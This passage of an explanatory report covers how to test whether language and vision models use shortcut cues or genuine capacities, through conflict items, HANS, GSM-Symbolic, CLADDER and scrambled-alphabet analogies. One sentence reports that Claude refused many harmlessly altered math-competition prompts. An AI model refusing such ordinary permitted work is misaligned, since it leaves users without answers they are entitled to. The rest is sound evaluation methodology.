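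Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) drew a much stronger conclusion in *GSM-Symbolic*, suggesting that the language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of their 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79%, though GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. They also added an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Two models subtracted those five from the total. With such clauses, GPT-4o scored 63% and OpenAI's o1-preview 77%.

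The first part of this evidence has not held up well. The 5,000 new versions come from only 100 problems, so they are not 5,000 independent tests, and a score of 87% on 100 problems is uncertain by almost seven points either way. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for this and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, a confound that made the arithmetic harder. Allowing for it removed the effect in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

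*GSM-Symbolic* also can't rule out a memorised template, because a model that has learned the solution to a GSM8K problem could reuse it with new numbers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that nobody can show that such variants are absent from a model's training data, and that generating more versions of the same 100 templates does not make the test more precise.

All these models are old, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a retest from March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with irrelevant clauses were never released, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses. Accuracy at first dropped by nearly the same amount as in 2024. They then had GPT-5.5 remove every clause that a sensible reader might think relevant, such as a second price for the same item. On the 117 of 945 problems that remained, accuracy fell by at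 most two points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This shows that clearly irrelevant clauses did little harm to those three models. It is weaker evidence that the 2024 models were interpreting ambiguous questions sensibly, since small kiwis still count towards the total. The filter may have removed the most misleading clauses along with the ambiguous ones, because a language model misled by a clause could label it relevant.

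Results with other alterations are mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 text alterations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The leading models mostly coped, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts, while the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models fell by up to 54% on average. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score in reasoning mode by an average of 14.7 points, with the largest drop on GSM8K problems. Typing errors can remove information needed to solve a problem, so this drop is weaker evidence of memorisation than a drop on cleanly reworded problems would be.

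### Consistency across close variants

A model that uses a general rule should solve a problem's close variants about as reliably as the problem itself. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, 16 of which came out after July 2026. Its 544 prompts cover skills such as counting objects in a picture and reordering letters. They form 136 families, each with one original and three variants with different names, wording or layout. People got 91% of the originals right.

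Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times. They used the results to estimate accuracy on a single try and the chance of getting a whole family right if each of its four prompts were run four times.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

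Some of this fall comes from the scoring, since one error in 16 tries fails the family. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four prompts, whereas a model that lacked the skill a family tests should fail several. Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% of families entirely right, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four prompts were unrelated.

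Models from different companies often failed on the same prompt, so the failures weren't simply random slips either. In one family of prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three prompts, so some detail of that variant must have made it hard for them. These details were often visual, since about 73% of all wrong answers involved misreading an image.

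Memorised answers appear in the results, but rarely. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle and ignored the changed detail, or accepted a false premise, as would be expected if it had memorised a template. Fewer than one answer in ten was wrong, so these errors made up less than 1% of all answers. A language model classified the errors, so the figures are approximate. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to everyday questions.

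### Invented languages

Testing a model on variants of known problems does not show whether it can follow a rule that its training data would lead it away from. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this with descriptions of fictional languages. They challenged a strong reading of "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. On this reading, a language model's behaviour can be explained entirely by surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together.

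The invented languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones. The prompts described the rules in English but gave no example sentences, so the models had no pattern to continue. Familiar word sequences often led to the wrong output. One group of tasks required translation and had an answer key. Another changed which words should count as related in meaning. A third tested whether models used a feature because the instructions called for it or merely because the prompt mentioned it.

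The models were GPT-4o, Qwen with and without its reasoning mode, OLMo, and a Llama model without instruction training. Each produced 50 outputs per rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the key exactly, while others were far from it. The models still strongly tended towards familiar phrasing.

One clear case is enough to refute the claim that models can only reproduce surface patterns, and these results seem to provide several. They are not evidence that a model usually follows the rule when a cue would also work. Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and do not claim that models understand language as people do.

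### Proofs that nobody had

Solving an open problem is stronger evidence against recall than solving a reworded version of a solved one. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

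The models can't have recalled this proof, because nobody had one. A forgotten paper is very unlikely to have contained the solution to a conjecture that specialists had worked on for 35 years, though it might for an obscure problem. Most of the other rival explanations fail too. The models had no answer options to choose between by a cue or a favourite position, and Lean would have rejected an argument that only looked like a proof. The models must have used known methods and partial results, as mathematicians do, but if putting new details into a memorised solution had been enough, somebody would probably have done it earlier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, whose Lean version Kelly and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion.

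When a computer can check the result, a system can make many attempts at a proof and keep one that works, so it may succeed even with a low success rate per attempt. Finding a proof therefore does not show how often the system succeeds, or whether it is reliable on easy tasks.

Success in mathematics also does not establish other capacities. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got whole families right 92.5% of the time in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but 73.9% of the time in vision. A model that can work out an answer may still rely on a cue when one is available, as in the experiments without nouns.

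## Building test items on which the shortcut and the capacity disagree

Pfungst was using conflict items when he stayed bent over past the number of taps he had asked Hans for.

To write such items for a neural network, an evaluator can proceed as follows.

1. State the suspected rule precisely enough to work out its answer to any item. "The model relies on surface patterns" makes no particular prediction. "The model answers 'implied' whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first" does.
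2. Write conflict items, on which the rule gives the wrong answer. Keep their vocabulary, length and format as close as possible to those of ordinary items.
3. Write matched items, which resemble the conflict items except that the rule gives the right answer.
4. Give both kinds to people who don't know what the test is for. If they do much worse on the conflict items, something besides the cue is making those items hard.
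5. Score the two kinds separately.

A combined score can hide what a model is doing. Suppose a test has two possible answers and equal numbers of matched and conflict items.

| What the model does | Matched items | Conflict items | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the intended rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the cue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives the answer that is right on conflict items | 0% | 100% | 50% |

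Without the matched items, the model in the last row would look perfect.

### Sentence pairs that share their words

HANS, the test on which the 100 BERT runs differed so widely, follows this procedure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MultiNLI had adopted three rules for deciding that a premise implies a hypothesis:

- Lexical overlap: the hypothesis is implied if all its words appear in the premise.
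- Subsequence: it is implied if it appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words.
- Constituent: it is implied if it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

A network trained on MultiNLI might learn the lexical overlap rule because the rule gives the right answer for 2,158 training items and the wrong one for only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care". A network could get these 133 right by learning a second rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

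The table gives an example of each kind of item, along with BERT's accuracy on all items of that kind.

| Rule | Matched item (implied) | Conflict item (not implied) | BERT, matched | BERT, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
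| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Three networks from 2016 and 2017 scored at least 93% on every kind of matched item and at most 11% on every kind of conflict item. Guessing would have given 50%, so the networks' errors on conflict items were systematic, in the direction that the rules predict.

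McCoy and colleagues generated the items from templates such as "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]". Each of the three rules had five templates for matched items and five for conflict items, with 1,000 items per template, or 30,000 in all. They chose words so that any noun could plausibly go with any verb, because a network could otherwise reject a sentence like "the book read the student" just for being absurd. For sentences that depend on how a particular verb works, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction.

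Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97% on HANS, but 95 crowd workers averaged only 76%, compared with 92% for similar workers on MultiNLI. HANS is therefore harder than MultiNLI for people too. However, the crowd workers did about equally well on the matched items (75%) and the conflict items (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the networks failed almost only on the conflict items.

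BERT did not always follow the rules. About half the time, it correctly labelled a clause after a word like "if" or "unless" as not implied. But it never labelled "the artist mentioned the senators" as not implied by "the senators mentioned the artist".

### Later scores on HANS

BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI in the usual way still fails on conflict items. *UNMASK* (2026) reports accuracies of 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds. The best method it tested for reducing reliance on cues raised these to 55%, 19% and 35% without lowering accuracy on matched items. Another method, LEACE, also improved accuracy on the conflict items, but accuracy on the matched ones fell to 72%. Part of the improvement with LEACE probably came from making the model less likely to answer "implied" on any item.

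Larger models do better on HANS. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that GPT-4o scored 82%, with or without five worked examples in the prompt. They cite 75% for GPT-3.5 from earlier work, and their own fine-tuned BERT scored 52%. All three scores combine matched and conflict items. They also report that BERT answered "implied" on 94.7% of items, which works out to roughly 97% correct on matched items and 7% on conflict items.

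Min and colleagues don't give that figure for GPT-4o, but its score rose to 87% when they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt. They think the diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences and so made the model answer "no" more often. If that is why the score rose, at least some of GPT-4o's earlier mistakes were probably wrong "yes" answers, which the overlap rules predict.

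Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS with no worked examples but much better with even one, and larger models did better than smaller ones. A single example is unlikely to teach a model syntax, so the low scores without examples probably reflect unfamiliarity with the task. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 52.3%, close to chance.

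GPT-4o came out in 2024, so none of this is good evidence about the leading models of late 2026. A high HANS score from one of those models would also be hard to interpret, because the items and the code that generates them have been public since 2019.

### Other ways to make the items

Templates give an evaluator a lot of control, but only over cues that someone already suspects. Other designs trade some of that control for different advantages.

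| Design | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Templates aimed at one cue | The evaluator can state the suspected rule exactly | Stilted items, and no test of unsuspected cues |
| Contrast sets | A dataset already exists and its cues are unknown | Expert editing is slow, so the sets are small |
| Counterfactual rewriting | The evaluator also needs items for training | The rewriters' habits can become new cues |
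| Procedurally generated items | A program can compute the right answer | The program's regularities can become new cues |
| Data from another source | The system will be used somewhere new | Many things change at once |

Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020. Experts on a dataset make small edits to existing test items, usually changing the right answer. In a film review, for example, an editor might change "I expected to be bored and wasn't" to "I expected to be bored and was". The length, style and film title stay the same, so any of these cues that predicted the original answer now predicts the wrong one, even if nobody had thought of it. Across ten datasets, models of the time did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the originals.

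Counterfactual rewriting is similar, but crowd workers do the editing and the results can also serve as training data. Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had workers revise film reviews and sentence pairs to fit a different label, changing no more than necessary. Classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the revised ones, and classifiers trained on the revised texts did badly on the originals. The second result suggests that the revised texts had patterns of their own.

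Small edits can also make an item absurd. Swapping the subject and object of "the student read the book" gives "the book read the student," which a model can reject without comparing it with the premise. This is one reason McCoy and colleagues preferred templates.

### Scans from another hospital

An evaluator who doesn't suspect a particular cue can test the model on a second dataset that someone else collected. Cues that come from how the first dataset was built will often be missing or misleading in the second.

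The best-known case is a pneumonia classifier that recognised which hospital a scan came from. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. They tested whether it ranked a scan with pneumonia above a scan without it, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 93.1% of the time on new scans from the same two institutions, but 81.5% of the time on scans from a third, in Indiana.

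About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model that ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking for disease, would have scored 86.1%. Networks could identify the institution from the scan more than 99.9% of the time.

The drop in Indiana could have had other causes, such as different equipment or patients, so Zech and colleagues also varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data. They first selected training scans so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from those institutions. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one of them, performance rose on scans from the training institutions but not in Indiana. This is much better evidence than the original drop that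 the network used the hospital as a cue. The study tested image networks from 2018, and later medical systems would need their own tests.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) examines article length as a cue for detecting fake news in Urdu. In one dataset, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model from 2019, was trained on this dataset and distinguished fake from real very well on new articles from it. In a second dataset, both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words and about half the articles were fake, but the model classified 99.7% of the articles as fake.

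A model trained on the second dataset, where length was no help, did much better when tested on the first. This asymmetry is consistent with the first model relying on length. But the two datasets also covered different topics, with more politics in one and more cricket and films in the other. Cutting the articles in the second dataset to various lengths would test the explanation more directly, because the topics would stay the same.

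### Generated questions with cues of their own

When a program generates the test questions, an evaluator can produce new ones at any time, and no model can have memorised them. A model could still have learned patterns that the program's questions share.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found this problem in CLADDER, a widely used 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question describes which things influence which, gives some probabilities and asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Suppose 50% of people who take a drug recover, compared with 30% of those who don't. The drug may still be useless if healthier people are more likely to take it, so working out whether it helps requires the description of what influences what.

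In CLADDER's questions of this type, however, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, so the program produces almost no conflict items for the mistake that a test of causal reasoning ought to catch. In another type of question, the right answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing does or does not affect another.

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the question's length, whether it contained certain phrases and which probability was larger. It got 87% right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 84% without reasoning and 94% with it. When the researchers removed the background conditions and the description of what influences what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities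 needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

They conclude that the models have most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its data in their training sets. The evidence that the benchmark is flawed is very strong. The evidence about why the models succeed is more mixed:

- A model may compare the two probabilities without ever having seen CLADDER. OLMo 3.1 32B, which had probably not been trained on it, scored 97% on questions about the effect of an action but only 64% overall.
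- The random forest did no better than chance (49%) on one type of question, about what would have happened under fixed rules. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% of these right. Other shortcuts may exist, but the ones in the random forest's features don't explain this result.
- On CounterBench, a separately built test of causal reasoning, every OpenAI model scored between 48% and 53%, even with reasoning. But the random forest scored 79%, so CounterBench seems to contain surface patterns too, and the models were not using them. They also had to answer in one word, which may have hurt them.

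For future tests, Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator and its output private, or making the generator so realistic that its only patterns are ones that hold in the world, though they think the latter is unlikely to work. If neither is possible, they suggest reporting the score of a simple classifier trained on the public data. This check takes little effort, and anyone who had tried it on CLADDER in 2023 would have found the problem. Evaluators could also change the generator so that the obvious comparison is wrong half the time.

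### A cat with elephant skin

People can draw too broad a conclusion even from a well-made conflict item. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether image networks recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do. They used style transfer to give the shape of one object the surface texture of another. A ResNet-50 network's top answer for an image of a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

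The experiment used 1,280 such images in 16 object categories, made only from originals that all four networks had recognised. People saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Who answered | Chose the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
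| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The same kind of network can therefore learn to rely on shape, and the preference for texture came at least partly from the training data.

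Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test images. Textures taken from objects such as boats or chairs carried over the objects' colours and parts of their outlines. The texture also filled the background, so the images contained much more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

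Their own experiment used ordinary photographs, with no conflicts between features, and weakened one feature at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid for the shapes of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

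| Who answered | Overall shape disrupted | Shapes of parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on the shapes of parts and have no built-in bias towards texture.

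The two results can both be right. Suppose a network gives texture two votes and shape one. It labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" every time. If the cat's texture is smoothed away instead, the only remaining vote is for "cat", so the network loses no accuracy. The conflict test measures which feature wins when two disagree, while the suppression test measures how well the network manages without one of them. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) similarly separates how much shape information a network contains from how much that information contributes to its answers.

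The suppression test did not weaken the features equally. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore seem to depend more on shape simply because the test removed more of it. The researchers also report similar patterns with a blur that removes more texture, though that blur removes more shape as well. Shuffling also adds straight edges that ordinary photographs don't contain.

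The conflict test is the better guide to whether a network will fail on objects with misleading surfaces, such as a car painted with leopard spots, and the suppression test is the better guide for blurred or partly hidden objects. A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and participants were told in the instructions that there was no right answer. So the conflict images reveal a difference between networks and people, but a network that answers "elephant" has not made a mistake in the way that BERT did on HANS.

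### Training on a few of the new items

A model may fail on conflict items because its training data didn't favor the intended rule over the shortcut, or because it can't learn the intended rule. In 2019 Nelson Liu, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith proposed a way to distinguish these causes, which they called inoculation by fine-tuning. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on a small number of conflict items, then retests it on both the conflict test and the original test.

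- If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably had a gap.
- If it still fails on the new test, the model may be unable to learn the rule, at least from so few examples.
- If it improves on the new test but gets worse on the original, the two tests probably differ in other ways, such as how they label similar items.

Liu and colleagues applied this to several tests on which models of the time did badly. Some tests stopped being hard after the models were trained on a handful of examples, while others stayed hard.

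McCoy and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, adding 30,000 new HANS-like items to MultiNLI's training set. BERT then got every kind of HANS item right, and its MultiNLI score barely changed (from 84.1% to 84.4%). One of the older networks, which ignores word order, reached only 26% on the lexical overlap conflict items. No amount of training data would let it distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor", because it represents both sentences identically. BERT had failed because its original training data lacked the right examples, which fits earlier evidence that it could already distinguish subjects from objects in other tasks.

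Training longer on the original data may also help. Min and colleagues note that fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its HANS score.

A perfect score after fine-tuning could just mean that BERT had memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those. The results varied a lot:

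| Type of item left out of training | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. (not implied) | 0% | 100% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. (not implied) | 22% | 98% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. (not implied) | 39% | 8% |
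| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. (implied) | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, BERT went from always right to always wrong. The added data contained passive sentences, but only ones where the hypothesis was not implied. The conflict items removed one shortcut, but they may have taught BERT another, that a passive premise never implies anything.

Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, on CLADDER. The models initially scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 questions and above 94% after 16,000. Much of what they learned was probably CLADDER's patterns, since the smallest model improved about as fast as the largest and the random forest had reached 87% from surface features alone. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, however, the gains would look like a little practice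 had filled a gap in the training data. On CounterBench, versions trained on 4,000 questions scored between 59% and 72%, still below the random forest.

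## Interpreting a failed test

A model that fails a conflict item may lack the capacity, or it may have the capacity but fail because of something else in the item. In Scarf's version of the hill scenes, infants may have chosen the wrong character because the climber's loose pupils hid its goal, rather than because they couldn't judge helpers. An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the capacity it measures, such as long output or a particular answer format.

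### Auxiliary demands

Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers treat success and failure inconsistently. Researchers are suspicious of a model's good scores but tend to accept bad ones as proof that the model lacks the competence.

One way to test whether a model is sensitive to subject-verb agreement is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better English sentence, 1 or 2. Another is to skip the question and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. The model passes if "Every child has studied" is more probable. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods in 2024 and found that models often did better on the second.

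Millière and Rathkopf call the request for a judgement a demand because it lowers performance, and auxiliary because judging sentences is a different ability from keeping track of grammar. Whether the request is auxiliary depends on the evaluator's claim. If the claim is that a model can correct students' essays, giving explicit judgements is part of the capacity, and a model that can't give them has failed.

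A model can also fail because it has too little computation available. A language model that must answer at once is roughly like a student doing a long sum without paper. Millière and Rathkopf tried an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because the "___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks". This is a single example, but only the amount of computation had changed.

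Millière and Rathkopf also describe interference inside a network. Small transformers trained on modular addition can develop a general method for it while memorised answers still spoil their results on new sums. They respond to the objection that such an easily disrupted competence isn't worth much by arguing that the general method exists as a separate part of the network, a claim that test scores can't settle.

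A determined supporter can find an auxiliary demand in any test, so an appeal to one should count for little until somebody has removed the demand and repeated the test.

### Five checks

The table lists ways to do that.

| Check | Result if a demand is the obstacle | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the answer in another format | The model does better | Answer options can introduce new cues |
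| Compare the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of having the model write one | The right answer is more probable | Short or common answers tend to be more probable anyway, and many companies don't release the probabilities |
| Allow more room to reason | The model does better | The model may use the room to find a shortcut |
| Set a control task with the same demands that doesn't need the capacity | The model fails this too | The demand may be lighter in the control than in the real task |
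| Give the model the instructions and practice that people had | The gap with people narrows | Worked examples may teach a pattern that gives the answer away |

A model that lacks the capacity should pass the control task and gain little from the other four changes. An easier format can also raise the score of a model that relies on a shortcut, so the evaluator needs to repeat the earlier checks for cues on the new version.

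The control task can give a rough estimate of how much of the failure the demand explains. Suppose a model solves 24% of analogies in a scrambled alphabet and, on the control task, finds the required letter in that alphabet 30% of the time. If a right answer needs both steps and the errors are independent, the model gets the analogy itself right about 80% of the time (24/30). If it had found the letter 95% of the time, the estimate would be about 25%, and the demand would explain very little of the failure.

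### The same instructions and practice

Comparisons with people are often unfair because people get more help. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", for example, "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns come between them. People did better than the models on the hard cases, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had to continue the sentences with no explanation of the task.

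Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2024 with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, and put a few example sentences in the prompt. The model then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences. The model's improvement did not depend much on which structures and words the examples used, which makes it less likely that the examples had just taught it a trick, and people had practised far more than the model.

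The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair", and suggested three ways to do this. Experimenters can impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on people, or give each a different task that suits it and tests the same ability. Geirhos and colleagues used something like the second method when they showed people each picture for only a fifth of a second.

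Unequal practice can favour the model too, as it did when a text-only model beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The dispute over GPT-3's analogies, which began with the letter puzzles described earlier, shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as an auxiliary demand.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were about 1.8 times the students' on letter strings and about 1.9 times on digit matrices, where the solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid of numbers. Webb and colleagues invented the digit matrices for the study, so GPT-3 can't have memorised them. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later confirmed the digit-matrix result with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B.

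Hodel and West (2023) raised the first objection in *Response*. They scrambled the alphabet and made the changes span two letters instead of one, and GPT-3 mostly failed while people still did well. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, then tested alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and alphabets made of symbols. Across all of these and the ordinary alphabet, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed about the same across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell.

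*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) extended this to digit matrices and to stories, where the solver chooses which of two stories is more like a third.

| Test | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrix, last cell missing | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Digit matrix, randomly chosen cell missing | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Digit matrix, symbols in place of digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |
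| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | not run | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | not run | 72% |

There were only 18 stories, so the last two rows are weak evidence. The second row is much stronger evidence. Moving the gap lowered both models' scores by about 33 points, though it shouldn't matter to someone who has understood the pattern.

The contrast with people is also less clear on harder letter puzzles. When the second string had an extra twist, such as running backwards, people averaged only 36% across the alphabets they saw, and GPT-3 averaged 33%. On puzzles with three twists, all scores were low, whatever the alphabet.

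#### The reply about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) attributed language models' failures on scrambled-alphabet puzzles to an auxiliary demand, the need to count along a list, which models of the time did badly. Their scrambled alphabet included the runs k w b f z t and q a h v g m. In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver must change k w b f in the same way. The answer is k w b t, because m comes two places after v, and t comes two places after f.

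The researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, but didn't tell it to use code for counting. It typically wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, and then solved the puzzles about as well as people did. Without code, it got 21.7% right. With the same set-up but instructions not to run code, it got 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not from a difference in the prompts. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step without code helped, but not nearly enough to match people.

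In a separate check, GPT-4 gave the correct distance between two letters in the scrambled alphabet only 10.8% of the time. This is a control task of the kind described above, since it requires counting but no analogy.

The details in the preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), are more mixed. GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. Ten of the two-letter puzzles involved extending a sequence. GPT-4 failed nine of them, each time assuming that the step was one without using code to check, and solved the tenth, where it did check. This pattern fits the counting explanation very well.

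However, it also failed all 20 puzzles that required it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. In 16 of these, its answer followed another rule that fits the example. If "a b c w e" becomes "a b c d e", the rule could be "restore the order" or "replace the fourth letter with d", but the scoring accepts only the first. Trouble with counting doesn't explain these answers, and they are arguably not wrong, though most people would find them less natural.

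#### Does the puzzle require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the reply. They argued that a solver only has to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet shown, and doesn't need to know that b is its 6th letter and p its 21st. They had already tested GPT-4 on this, and it could nearly always name the next or previous letter in their altered alphabets. They had also tried a prompt modelled on the instructions for people, including a worked example, but used a different one because the models did better with it.

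Each side had a control task, but the two controls supported opposite conclusions, partly because they measured different things. Naming the letter after v takes one step, whereas noticing that m comes two places after v requires comparing positions. The alphabets also differed. Lewis and Mitchell moved at most 20 letters, and many neighbouring pairs stayed together.

Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues. They point out that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but that this is trivial for someone looking at the alphabet and was hard for a model that couldn't count reliably. This seems right for the two-letter puzzles. But GPT-4 often failed one-letter puzzces in a mildly altered alphabet even though it had shown that it could do the step, so trouble with counting is a less convincing explanation there. It also doesn't explain the errors on digit matrices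 with a gap in an unusual place, because GPT-4 identified the position of the gap correctly in nine tests out of nine and the patterns had not changed.

The two sides' main claims are compatible, though. GPT-4 could often find the analogy when something else did the counting, but without that help it was much less robust than people.

#### Current models

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 1,200 of these puzzles each, all in one scrambled alphabet.

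| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

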